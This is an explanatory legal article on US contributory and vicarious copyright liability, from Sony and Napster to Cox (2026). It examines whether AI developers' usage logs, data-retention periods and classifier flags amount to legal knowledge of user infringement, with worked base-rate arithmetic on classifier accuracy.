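# When an AI developer's logs of user misuse become legal knowledge: the Napster test and what replaced it

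## When is a company liable for copyright infringement by its users?

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. In United States copyright law, it allows a copyright owner to sue a business whose product or service an infringer used, either alongside the infringer or instead of them. Copyright owners have brought such claims against a film producer, a concert manager, a flea market operator, the maker of a video recorder, file-sharing services and internet providers. Companies that run AI chatbots and image generators can face the same kind of claim when a user gets a system to reproduce a protected work.

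For decades, much of the argument in these cases was about what the company knew of its users' conduct, and in how much detail. AI developers keep extensive usage logs, which record users' prompts, the outputs they get back, their accounts, and the flags that a classifier (a program that sorts text or images) automatically puts on conversations that may break the rules. Whether these logs amount to knowledge in the legal sense depends on rules that judges made for older technologies. Those rules recently lost some of their force when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that knowing of users' infringement is not enough, by itself, to make a service provider liable for contributing to it. The Court based that holding largely on its own older cases, so those cases are still the place to start.

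### Direct, contributory and vicarious infringement

Congress gave copyright owners the exclusive rights to copy a work, adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it in public. Direct infringement is doing any of these things without permission. To make a basic case, the owner has to show that he holds the right and that the defendant violated it. Direct infringement requires no proof of intent, according to Thompson Coburn's *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026), a law firm's note on Cox. Someone who copies a photograph in the honest belief that it is free to use has still infringed. The defendant's belief mainly affects damages, since a willful infringer can owe up to $150,000 for each work. The most important exception is fair use, under which a court excuses some unlicensed uses after weighing their purpose, the kind of work, how much of it the user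 took and the effect on its market.

Contributory infringement is liability for another person's infringement because of one's own part in it. Judges developed the doctrine, which is not written into the Copyright Act, and the Supreme Court first applied it in a case about a silent film. As Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the Kalem Company filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without a license and sold the reels to distributors, who supplied theaters. Kalem did not put on the shows itself, but it had advertised the film for such shows, and in 1911 the Court held it liable. Justice Holmes contrasted Kalem with the seller of an ordinary article, such as liquor, who does not become an accomplice merely by supposing or knowing, with indifference, that a customer intends something unlawful.

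Sixty years later, in *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971), the federal appeals court in New York stated the rule that lower courts used until Cox. Under that rule, a person is a contributory infringer if he knows of the infringing activity and induces it, causes it or materially contributes to it. This led to two theories of liability, inducement and material contribution. Inducement means promoting a product or service for infringing use, as Kalem did. Material contribution means knowing of an infringement and substantially helping it, even without encouraging it. A company's records matter most for material contribution, because knowledge is one of the two things a plaintiff must prove.

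Vicarious infringement has a different origin, the old rule that an employer is liable for what its employees do at work. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it, even if it doesn't know that anyone is infringing. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), which set the knowledge rule for online services, Judge Beezer drew on an earlier case about a flea market where vendors sold counterfeit recordings. The market's operator had control because it could expel any vendor for any reason. A company has a financial interest if the infringing goods act as a "draw" for customers.

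A company can be liable for contributory or vicarious infringement only if someone else infringed directly. If its users did not infringe, it is not liable under either doctrine, however much it knew or earned. Defendants therefore usually begin by arguing that their users did not infringe, as Sony and Napster both did.

### Sony and the video recorder

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that could tape a television program while its owner was out. The studios wanted damages from Sony and an order to stop it making and marketing the machine, but they asked for nothing from the people doing the taping. Both sides surveyed Betamax owners and found that most chiefly recorded programs to watch once, later, and then erase, a practice the courts called time-shifting, though many had also built up libraries of tapes. According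 to Ochoa, Americans had about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial and had bought some 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

The trial judge ruled for Sony. He assumed that the company had constructive knowledge of infringement, which is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who had reason to know, but he thought this was not enough to make it liable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him. It reasoned that copying television programs was the machine's main use, so the law could treat Sony as knowing about it. The Supreme Court then reversed the Ninth Circuit by five votes to four. Ochoa recounts that the justices had first voted five to four against Sony, and that Justice O'Connor changed sides after a second round of argument.

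In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, accepted that judges could hold one party liable for another's infringement even though the Copyright Act did not provide for it. But he pointed out that in earlier cases the defendant had usually had an ongoing relationship with the infringer and could control what the infringer did with the work. Sony's only contact with Betamax users came "at the moment of sale." No Sony employee had dealt with the people who taped the studios' programs, and there was no evidence that Sony's advertising had influenced the copying. Liability would therefore have to rest on Sony's having sold the machine with constructive knowledge that customers might use it to infringe, and Stevens found no precedent for that in copyright law.

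Stevens took his rule from patent law. Under the Patent Act, a seller is liable for supplying a component he knows is specially made to infringe a patent, but not for supplying a "staple article," an ordinary product suitable for substantial lawful use. Otherwise a patent holder could stop the sale of an ordinary product because some buyers used it to infringe, and would in effect control the market for something he had not invented. Stevens saw the same danger in letting two film studios block the sale of video recorders. He therefore held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

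As Ochoa notes, Stevens gave three versions of this test in three consecutive sentences: a product widely used for legitimate purposes, a product merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses, and a product capable of commercially significant ones. The differences didn't affect the result, because he thought time-shifting passed all three. The studios' combined share of television programming was well under 10 percent, and many other owners were happy to have viewers record their shows. The professional sports leagues and Fred Rogers, the host of a popular children's program, testified to that effect. Stevens also held that viewers who taped the studios' own programs without permission were making fair use of them, because the studios had failed to show that the taping was likely to harm them.

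Under the resulting rule, the Sony protection, selling a product capable of substantial lawful use does not by itself make the seller liable for buyers' infringement. A court may not infer the seller's guilt from the sale and a general awareness that some buyers will misuse the product. How far the rule reaches beyond that is less clear, because much of the opinion rests on Sony having no further dealings with buyers after the sale. Ochoa uses this point to argue against the majority in Cox. Sony could not know which buyers would infringe, but a company that provides a service continues to deal with its users and may learn which ones do.

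### Napster's index and its conduct

Napster was such a service. Shawn Fanning created it as a nineteen-year-old college student. According to Greene's *Reconciling Napster with the Sony Decision and Recent Amendments to Copyright Law*, it gave music fans an unlimited supply of free music from October 1999 to March 2001.

A user downloaded Napster's software, registered a name and password, and saved songs as MP3 files (a compressed audio format) in a folder on his own computer. When he logged on, the software checked that the files were in the right format and sent their names to Napster's servers, which added them to a central index of the files of everyone then online. When another user searched for an artist or title, the server returned the file names that matched. If she picked one, the server gave her computer the internet address of the computer that held the file, and the song was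 sent directly from one machine to the other. Napster never held a copy of a song or examined the contents of a file. It had only the file names, which users made up and sometimes misspelled.

The record companies sued, and in July 2000 the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a defendant until the trial. The Ninth Circuit's February 2001 decision was therefore a judgment about who would probably win. The first question, whether users were infringing, was easy to answer. The trial court had found that as much as 87 percent of the files on Napster might be under copyright and that the plaintiffs might own or administer the rights in more than 70 percent. People who offered files for others to copy violated the right of distribution, and people who downloaded them violated the right of reproduction. Napster argued fair use, saying that some users were sampling songs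 before buying them and that some already owned the music on CD. Judge Beezer rejected both arguments. He observed that Betamax owners had watched their tapes at home, while anyone who listed a song on Napster was offering it to millions of strangers.

The harder question was what Napster knew. The trial court found that it had both actual knowledge, meaning real awareness of a fact, and constructive knowledge. The evidence of actual knowledge was a document by co-founder Sean Parker about the need to stay ignorant of users' real names and internet addresses "since they are exchanging pirated music," and a notice of more than 12,000 infringing files from the Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade body. The evidence of constructive knowledge was more circumstantial. Napster's executives had worked in the recording industry, had enforced intellectual property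 rights elsewhere, had downloaded copyrighted songs from the service themselves, and had promoted it with screenshots showing infringing files.

Parker's document is damaging, but it shows only a general awareness that users were trading pirated music and identifies no song or user. Of these items, only the trade association's notice pointed to particular files. Napster said it had terminated the users offering those files, but the trial court held this insufficient because the same songs were still available from other users. In effect, the court treated the notice as giving Napster knowledge about the songs themselves, so Napster had to act on it wherever they turned up next.

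Napster's main defense was Sony. It argued that its system deserved the protection the Betamax had received because it could carry lawful as well as infringing music. Beezer separated the architecture of the system from "Napster's conduct in relation to the operational capacity of the system," and he agreed with Napster about the architecture. The trial court had erred by looking only at how people were then using the service, because the test under Sony is what a product is capable of. He refused to attribute knowledge to Napster merely because people can use file-sharing technology to infringe. He wrote that an operator with no specific information identifying infringing activity cannot be liable just because its system's structure allows the exchange of copyrighted material. Forbidding a network on that ground would contradict Sony and might shut down lawful activity along with the unlawful.

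Beezer considered Napster's conduct separately. Borrowing from a 1995 case about an online bulletin board, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, he held that an operator who learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it both knows of the infringement and contributes to it. Under this Napster test, an operator is liable if it actually knows of specific infringing material on its system, could act, and does not. Napster met all three conditions because it knew of specific files, could have blocked the people supplying them, and had left the material up. The court found material contribution with little discussion, because users could not have found the songs as easily without Napster's index.

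The 87 percent estimate helped to prove that users were infringing, but it had almost no part in the finding that Napster knew about the infringement. Beezer based that finding on the record "regardless of the number of Napster's infringing versus noninfringing uses." Contributory liability therefore depended on whether a service knew of particular infringing material and left it in place, however much infringement its users committed.

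Napster might not have escaped vicarious liability. Beezer held that the Sony protection does not apply to that claim, and he thought the record companies would probably win on it too. Napster's future revenue depended on gaining more users, and the free music attracted them. The company had also reserved the right to refuse service and close accounts at its discretion. A company in that position must use its power to police "to its fullest extent" and may not ignore infringement it could detect. But Napster's servers did not read the contents of files, so the "premises" it had to police were limited to its index of file names.

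### Notice first, then blocking

The trial court's original order made Napster entirely responsible for keeping the plaintiffs' music off its service. The Ninth Circuit found this too broad and divided the responsibility. The record companies had to notify Napster of their works, and of files containing them, before Napster had any duty to block. After that, Napster had to police its index within the limits of the system.

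Chief Judge Marilyn Hall Patel turned this into instructions on 5 March 2001, issuing substantially the same order in each of five related suits, including the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Metallica v. Napster, Inc* (2001). For each work, the owner had to supply the title, the composer or performer, the name of at least one file on Napster containing it, and a certification that the owner held the rights. Napster then had three business days to block files containing the work from its index, and it had to check the names of users' files when the users logged on. Both sides had to look for misspellings and other variations.

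Patel saw a problem with the appeals court's phrase "specific infringing files." A file was on Napster only while the person offering it was logged on, and the next person might offer the same song under another name. If the owners had to name every file, she wrote, their relief "would be illusory." She ordered Napster to search its index for the works on lists the owners provided, and the results would count as the "reasonable knowledge" that the appeals court required. Once it had a list, Napster could therefore acquire legal knowledge from its own records.

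In its compliance report that month, Napster said it had entered about 26,000 pairs of artists and titles into a filter that screened file names. Users evaded this filter by changing the names. Napster then installed a second filter that analyzed the sound of each recording, and took file transfers offline during the installation. After three months of supervision, Patel ordered Napster to keep transfers switched off until it could block the listed works reliably, saying the standard was "to get it down to zero."

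Both sides appealed. The record companies objected to supplying file names at all, while Napster argued that its duty to police was vague and that the shutdown order improperly imposed a new "zero tolerance" standard. In March 2002 the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel on every point (FindLaw, *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*). The judges explained that zero tolerance applied only to works whose owners had given proper notice, and that Napster had to do everything feasible for those works. According to Ochoa, Napster could not comply with the modified injunction and had to shut down.

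The 2001 opinion was less consistent about knowledge than the Napster test suggests. Beezer began with the traditional rule that a contributory infringer must "know or have reason to know" of the infringement, and he endorsed the findings of both actual and constructive knowledge. He then relied on Napster's "actual, specific knowledge" to explain why the Sony decision did not protect Napster. For the injunction, he referred to "reasonable knowledge" of specific files and to what Napster "knows or should know." Napster had received a list of 12,000 files, so the result did not depend on which phrase he used. The difference mattered to later defendants who had received no such list, and courts have since read the opinion differently on whether constructive knowledge is enough.

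## How specific must knowledge of infringement be?

Between 2001 and 2026, appeals courts disagreed about whether a copyright owner had to prove that a company actually knew of infringement, deliberately avoided learning of it, or only failed to notice what a careful company would have noticed. They also disagreed about how specific the knowledge had to be, since a company can be certain that its users are infringing without being able to name any of them.

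### What a company can know

A company may know some facts about an infringement without knowing others. These facts include which work a user copied and who owns it, which user copied it, what the user did and when, and where the copy sits on the company's system. They also include whether the act was unlawful, meaning that the user had no license or other legal excuse.

Record companies supplied most of this detail when they sued sixteen anonymous file sharers in 2008, in the case that became the Second Circuit's *Arista Records, LLC v. Doe 3* (2010). For each defendant they listed an internet address at a stated date and time, the file-sharing network, between six and ten song titles, and the company that owned each song. To learn the defendants' names, they needed to subpoena the State University of New York at Albany, the defendants' internet provider.

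Online services rarely have such complete information. An internet access provider can learn which subscriber shared a song but have no copy on its own equipment to delete. A search engine can know the address of a page with a stolen photograph but not who runs the page. It is often hardest to establish that a copy is unlawful, because licensed and pirated copies of a song can be identical.

### The Second Circuit: a reason to know is enough

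The Second Circuit, the New York appeals court that had decided *Gershwin*, set the weakest requirement. *Gershwin* made "knowledge of the infringing activity" a condition of liability without explaining how detailed the knowledge must be. In *Doe 3*, Judge Kearse called the standard "an objective one" and applied it to people who "know or have reason to know" of the direct infringement, citing *Napster* for the phrase. Under that standard, a company can be liable if a reasonable person with the same facts would have concluded that infringement was happening, even if the company never drew that conclusion.

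One of the file sharers was trying to block the subpoena by arguing that the First Amendment protected his anonymity. No operator's knowledge was at issue, so the court's decision did not depend on Kearse's sentence. Trial judges in New York still relied on the sentence as the rule for operators.

A year earlier, one of those trial judges had gone further. In *Arista Records v. Usenet.com* (2009), the defendant sold access to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups through which people also exchange files. Judge Baer held that a company's knowledge could be actual or constructive and that "knowledge of specific infringements is not required." He had plenty of evidence of general knowledge. Employees described the service's main audience as people who wanted free music, customers told support staff they were downloading copyrighted material, and the marketing department wrote promotional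 essays to win over former Napster users. Some employees had downloaded the plaintiffs' songs themselves.

The holding is weaker authority than it appears. Usenet.com had also received explicit notice of thousands of copies of the plaintiffs' recordings, so it might well have lost under a stricter rule too. It also did not contest the point. Its only defense to contributory infringement was the Sony protection, which Baer refused to apply because the company, unlike Sony, had a continuing relationship with its customers.

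The Second Circuit's standard had a lower limit. Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York described it in April 2025 in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, which dealt with several news publishers' suits over chatbots. A company must have more than a "generalized knowledge" that infringement is possible, though it need not know of specific infringements. To decide whether a company knew enough, judges ask whether it investigated or had reason to investigate, and they consider cease-and-desist letters, statements by officers and employees, promotional materials and the company's experience in the industry. Stein also pointed to an earlier suit against Amazon, in which the judge had found no knowledge partly because Amazon did not know that the plaintiff had any rights in the works. A plaintiff in New York therefore needed to show that the company had reason to suspect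 infringement involving his works, but not that it could identify the user, the act or the location of the copy.

### The Ninth Circuit: material that the operator can find

The Ninth Circuit's rule for online services began with *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A former Scientology minister who had become a critic of the church posted writings by its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to a Usenet group. He used a small bulletin board that reached the internet through Netcom, an access provider. The owners of Hubbard's copyrights complained to Netcom, which took no action against the postings. Judge Whyte, a trial judge in California, refused to rule for Netcom before trial. He reasoned that a jury could find Netcom had contributed to the infringement if it knew or should have known of it after the complaint and could still have limited the damage.

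Whyte also considered how an operator could verify a complaint. Hubbard's works carried copyright notices, which made it hard to claim ignorance. But Whyte wrote that an operator's lack of knowledge would be reasonable, and it would not be liable, if it could not verify a claim because the user might have a fair use defense, the copies carried no copyright notice, or the owner had not sent documents showing a likely infringement. His test therefore covered what an operator knew about a posting's unlawfulness as well as its existence and location.

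After *Napster* borrowed from Whyte's opinion, the Ninth Circuit restated the rule in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007). Perfect 10 sold access to nude photographs and complained that Google's image search led people to websites that had copied them without permission. The judges held that the operator of a computer system is liable if it actually knows that particular infringing material is available through the system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and keeps providing access. They thought Google's search engine substantially helped those websites distribute the pictures, even though the same help was available to every website. They sent the case back for the trial court to determine what Google knew and what measures it could have taken.

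Under this version of the rule, the operator must know which work is infringed and where it is on the system. The operator does not need to know who the infringer is, because Google could stop linking to a page without knowing who had put the photograph there. The reference to simple measures also means that the operator must know enough to act. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.21 Secondary Liability—Contributory Infringement—Elements and Burden of Proof*, treats *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) as an example of the rule. Users of Zillow, a real-estate website, had uploaded photographs that allegedly infringed, but the company had no means of identifying them. The court found no material contribution because Zillow lacked information "specific" enough to act on.

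In *Luvdarts LLC v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2013), Judge O'Scannlain required actual knowledge of specific *acts* of infringement. He took that phrase from *Napster*, whereas *Perfect 10* had used "specific material". Luvdarts sold greeting cards that people sent by phone as multimedia messages. Each card came with a notice allowing the buyer to share it once, but the phone networks did not enforce this limit, and Luvdarts sued four mobile carriers because customers kept forwarding the cards. It said that it had put the carriers on notice. It had sent them 150-page lists, apparently of every title it owned, with a demand for "accountability" covering about eighteen months.

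O'Scannlain found that Luvdarts's lists did not show which titles had been infringed, who had infringed them, or when. He compared them with the notices that copyright owners send to online services under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which must identify the infringing material and give the service enough information to locate it. He concluded that sending such vague lists amounted to telling the carriers that infringement was happening somewhere. He did not say whether a notice missing only one detail, such as the infringer's identity, would also have failed.

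### Willful blindness

A rule that requires actual knowledge gives companies a reason not to find out about infringement. The usual answer is the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. Its modern form comes from a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). A subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one of SEB's deep fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and gave a favorable opinion.

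The Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The subsidiary met both conditions, since it had good reason to expect a patent on a successful product and had withheld from its lawyer the detail most likely to lead him to the patent.

The test excludes recklessness and negligence. *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*, a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner, quotes the opinion on both. A reckless defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing, while a negligent defendant should have known of such a risk but did not. A music-hosting service is negligent if its managers never thought about piracy when any careful manager would have. It is reckless if they realize that many uploads are probably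 pirated and carry on without checking. It is willfully blind if they believe that a particular account is sharing a pirated album and tell the staff not to open the complaint about it.

Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected to treating willful blindness as knowledge and worried that the Court was endorsing the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge. But Foley & Lardner notes that he suggested a jury might have inferred actual knowledge from the same evidence. This matters for companies with detailed records, because deliberate steps to avoid a fact are often good evidence that someone already knew it.

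Luvdarts argued that the carriers had been willfully blind, and O'Scannlain applied the two conditions to them. He wrote that the carriers had at most been indifferent to the risk of infringement on their networks, and that the complaint described no deliberate action to avoid learning about it. He contrasted this with *In re Aimster* (2003), in which the federal appeals court in Chicago had ruled against a file-sharing service that could not see what its users were swapping because it encrypted their exchanges.

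O'Scannlain wrote that willful blindness must concern specific facts, but he stated the first condition as a belief that infringement was likely occurring on the carriers' networks. Almost any large network operator believes that, so a finding of willful blindness would depend almost entirely on the second condition. A company could then be willfully blind by avoiding information about infringement in general.

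### "Reason to know" survives in the Ninth Circuit

Courts in the western states continued to use "reason to know" even after *Luvdarts*. *Erickson Productions v. Kast* (2019) concerned three photographs on the website of a small wealth-management business. Kraig Kast had hired a developer to rebuild the site and said he wanted it to look like Wells Fargo's, and the developer copied three of Wells Fargo's licensed photographs. Kast testified that the developer did this without his consent. He had the pictures taken down the morning after the photographer complained, but he refused to pay. The trial judge told the jury that knowledge included having reason to know of the infringement, and the jury found Kast liable for $450,000.

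On appeal, Kast argued that liability required actual knowledge or willful blindness. He had not objected to the instruction at trial, so the Ninth Circuit reviewed it only for plain error. It found none because its own decisions conflicted. *Luvdarts* required actual knowledge or willful blindness, while *Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc* (2011), a case about a company that hosted websites selling counterfeit goods, had approved a "know or have reason to know" instruction. The court expressly left the conflict unresolved.

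The judges were firmer about damages. A court can award more than $30,000 per work only if the infringement was willful, and the trial judge had allowed the jury to find willfulness if Kast "should have known" that he was infringing. The judges held that this standard describes negligence, and that willfulness requires actual awareness, willful blindness or at least reckless disregard. They sent the question of willfulness back to the trial court. Without a finding of willfulness, Kast would owe no more than $90,000.

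The Ninth Circuit's standard remains largely unsettled. Its model jury instruction, revised in June 2026, still has jurors decide whether the defendant "knew or had reason to know of the infringing activity," while the commentary below it quotes the requirement of actual knowledge of specific material. Courts and commentators therefore disagree about whether the Second or the Ninth Circuit is stricter. The Southern District of New York assigns "reason to know" to the Second Circuit and actual knowledge to the Ninth. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a post on the Columbia Business Law Review's website, assigns "reason to know" to the Ninth and actual knowledge to the Second and Tenth. Both descriptions have some basis, since the Second Circuit required "knowledge" without qualification in *Gershwin* and the Ninth wrote "know or have reason to know" in *Napster*. For operators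 of online services, though, the Southern District's description fits the later decisions better, because *Perfect 10*, *Luvdarts* and *Zillow* all depended on whether the defendant had specific information.

### The Fourth Circuit: knowledge that a company can act on

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland to South Carolina, stated the strictest version of the knowledge requirement in *BMG Rights Management v. Cox Communications* (2018). BMG, a music company, had hired Rightscorp to find people sharing its songs and notify their internet providers, including Cox. Cox had a thirteen-strike process for complaints but hardly ever disconnected anyone permanently. It chose to delete Rightscorp's notices automatically, so more than a million never reached its staff. The trial judge told the jury that Cox was liable if it "knew or should have known" of the infringing activity and had materially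 contributed to it, and the jury found for BMG.

In ordering a new trial, the Fourth Circuit began with the question of intent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court had described contributory infringement as "intentionally inducing or encouraging" infringement. Cox had not urged anyone to infringe, but the law can presume that a person intends a result if he knows his actions are substantially certain to cause it. The judges gave the example of a company that leases video recorders, learns that specific customers use them to infringe, and renews those customers' leases anyway. Because the company knows those customers will almost certainly infringe again, a court may treat it as intending the infringement.

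Negligence cannot support this presumption, because someone who merely should have known of an infringement does not know that it will happen. The judges found the same distinction in patent law, in *Global-Tech*; in criminal law, which requires a person who aids a crime to have full knowledge of the circumstances; and in tort law, which requires that a helper "knows" the other person's conduct is wrongful. They held that a copyright owner must prove at least willful blindness.

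Under the trial judge's instructions, the jury could have held Cox liable for knowing that piracy of BMG's songs was going on among its customers, without knowing who was responsible. The appeals judges held that this was not enough, because Cox would know only that any given subscriber *might* be infringing. They required "specific enough knowledge of infringement that the defendant could do something about it." They corrected the instruction on willful blindness in the same way, so that Cox had to have avoided learning about specific instances, not just avoided confirming that its users infringed in general. This closed the gap that O'Scannlain had left.

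Cox most needed to know who the subscriber was, because it stored none of the songs, had no index to edit, and could only suspend or end someone's connection. Napster needed file names because it could remove files from its index, and Google needed page addresses because it could stop linking to those pages. Much of the apparent disagreement about which facts a company must know comes from differences in what each company could do.

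The court considered its rule close to the Ninth Circuit's and cited *Luvdarts* as agreeing with it. Despite the rule's strict wording, the court refused to enter judgment for Cox, because a jury could find that deleting a million notices was willful blindness to the specific infringements listed in them. It also denied Cox the protection of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which requires a provider to have a real policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The evidence on that point included Cox's own notes on individual customers and their conduct. Cox had kept one subscriber connected even though an employee had recorded that he was "well aware of his actions" and was upset at getting caught after years of sharing.

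### One notice under three standards

Suppose a record company tells an online service that one user shared one named song. The service takes no action and keeps serving the user. The table shows how each standard, as it stood before 2026, would probably apply.

| Court | State of mind required | Does the notice supply it? | What the service could still argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit | Actual knowledge, or reason to know | Yes, because it gives a reasonable company cause to investigate | The accusation was not credible enough to call for an investigation |
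| Ninth Circuit | Actual knowledge of specific infringement, or willful blindness to it ("reason to know" unsettled) | Yes, if the service can find the copy or the act from the details given | No simple measure would have stopped the infringement |
| Fourth Circuit | Actual knowledge of specific instances, or willful blindness to them | Yes, for that user and that act | One past act did not make further infringement by this user substantially certain |

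All three courts could find the service liable on a notice this detailed, but they would treat vaguer notices differently. If the record company writes only that many users are sharing its songs, a New York judge might find that the service had reason to investigate, particularly if its employees had noticed the same thing. The Ninth Circuit would compare the letter to the lists in Luvdarts, and the Fourth Circuit would call it generalized knowledge. If the letter names the song but not the user, the answer under the stricter standards depends on the type of service. A company that stores the file can search for the title and delete it, as Napster had to do with its index. An internet access provider would not know which customer to act against.

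Even the full notice is only an accusation, so it does not prove that the user broke the law. The user may have had a license, or the record company may have identified the wrong account. Under Whyte's ruling in *Netcom*, an operator is excused if it could not reasonably verify the complaint. The Fourth Circuit noted in *BMG* that a contributory infringer in patent law must know that the acts were infringing. But when interpreting the 1998 Act, the same judges rejected Cox's argument that a subscriber becomes a "repeat infringer" only after a court has ruled against him. None of these decisions establishes how certain a company must be that a user broke the law before it is liable for contributory infringement.

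*Contributory Copyright Infringement* reasonably objects that a strict standard requiring actual knowledge encourages AI companies to ignore obvious risks. The doctrine of willful blindness only partly answers this objection, because it requires a deliberate step, and a company that never sets up a way to look for infringement may not have taken one. The Fourth Circuit defended its rule on the ground that it reaches culpable conduct without burdening the development of technology.

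The *Brief of Google LLC, Amazon.com, Inc., Microsoft Corporation, Mozilla Corporation, and Pinterest* argued to the Supreme Court in 2025 that even the Fourth Circuit's standard allowed too much liability. By then, a second suit against Cox had produced a billion-dollar jury verdict. The companies objected that the Fourth Circuit had upheld liability for a mere failure to act, because Cox had not disconnected subscribers whom the record companies had accused. Requiring specific knowledge gives a provider little protection here, since a copyright owner can supply that knowledge by sending a notice. The companies asked the Court to require conscious, culpable conduct by the provider itself.

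## What do an AI developer's logs show about misuse?

Napster's servers held little more than file names that users had chosen. A company that runs an AI chatbot holds much more, because every exchange passes through computers that it runs or rents. If a user with an ordinary account asks for the full lyrics of a current hit song and the chatbot prints them, the developer has a record of the request, the answer and the user's account. It may also have a flag, if one of its classifiers marked the exchange as breaking the rules. Companies handle these records differently, depending partly on the kind of customer.

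### The conversation and the account

AI developers collect information about their users as well as the text they type. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects prompts, uploaded files and the chatbot's output, along with device identifiers, the user's internet address and general location, and details of any paid subscription. Unlike the record companies in *Doe 3*, an AI developer can usually trace a conversation to an account without a subpoena, although the account may carry a false name.

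Storage periods vary widely. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for its API, which other businesses use to build its models into their own products. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the periods for its consumer plans, and Google's notice gives them for the Gemini app.

| Record | OpenAI (API) | Anthropic (consumer plans) | Google (Gemini app) |
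|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Up to 30 days | No fixed period; gone within 30 days after the user deletes it | 18 months unless the user picks another period; 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity |
| Conversation that automated systems flag | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | No separate period; some data longer to prevent abuse |
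| Conversation used to improve the service | None, unless the customer opts in | Up to 5 years without identifying details, if the user allows it | Up to 3 years after human review, cut off from the account |

All three companies also keep data for longer when the law requires it, for instance under a court order.

Different parts of a record expire at different times, so a company can lose one fact about an infringement and keep another. Anthropic may keep a classifier's score for five years after deleting the text that was scored. In the song example, it could then show that a classifier had flagged the user's text, but not which song was involved. Google may keep the text of a reviewed chat for three years with no link to the user, so it would know the song but not the user.

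### Flags and blocked answers

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are versions of its Claude model prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations of its usage policy. Several can run at once during a conversation, each detecting one type of harm. A developer therefore gets flags only for the kinds of misuse it has chosen to look for. If it has no classifier for song lyrics, an answer that infringes copyright in them is logged like any other.

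A classifier judges what a text or image looks like, but developers can also identify a particular item by comparing a file with a database of known ones. Anthropic does this for images of child sexual abuse by matching hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) made 12,614 reports of such matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American body that collects them, and 2,018 reports of new material that a classifier had found. For lyrics, the equivalent would be to search the chatbot's answers against a catalog of songs, which would give the developer a title, and perhaps an owner, instead of a general suspicion. Napster's court-ordered filters worked this way. Even a perfect match would not settle the legal question, because some people who ask for a song's words wrote the song or have a license,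 whereas possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime for almost anyone.

Classifiers can also block an answer, and the model itself may refuse. A log entry for a flagged prompt is therefore poor evidence of infringement unless it also contains the output. If the chatbot declined to print a song's lyrics, the user obtained no copy, and there is no direct infringement for which the developer could share responsibility. A blocked answer may still matter because it shows that the developer foresaw the request, and music publishers have used Anthropic's guardrails against the company in court on similar grounds.

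### How often a flag is right

Because most conversations are harmless, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, and its model outputs protected lyrics in 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000. Its classifier catches 95 percent of these, which gives 9,500 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,990,000 conversations, which adds 99,900 false flags. Only 8.7 percent of the day's 109,400 flags are correct.

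The general formula, where *p* is the share of conversations with protected lyrics, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *w* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, is:

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

The table keeps *p* at 0.1 percent and *c* at 95 percent and changes only *w*.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
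|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 999 | 90.5% |

Even a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand produces more false flags than correct ones. At one minute per flag, checking the 109,400 flags in the first row by hand would take more than 1,800 hours, or about 230 people working eight-hour days.

If the developer in this example has measured its classifier's error rates, it can estimate quite accurately how many answers contained protected lyrics that day. But it should expect any one flagged conversation to be harmless. This is close to the generalized knowledge that the Fourth Circuit found insufficient in *BMG*. The same uncertainty also matters for willful blindness. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court put no number on the "high probability" that a defendant must believe in, but a flag that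 is right less than one time in ten is weak support for such a belief about a single conversation, while one that is right nine times in ten is much stronger support.

The classifier's flags are also more likely to be right where misuse is more common. Suppose an app built on the model attracts people looking for lyrics, so that 1,000 of its 10,000 conversations contain them. With the original error rates, the classifier flags 950 of these correctly and 90 of the others wrongly, so about 91 percent of its flags are right. A flag can therefore be strong evidence about a user of that app even when it would be weak evidence about a member of the general public.

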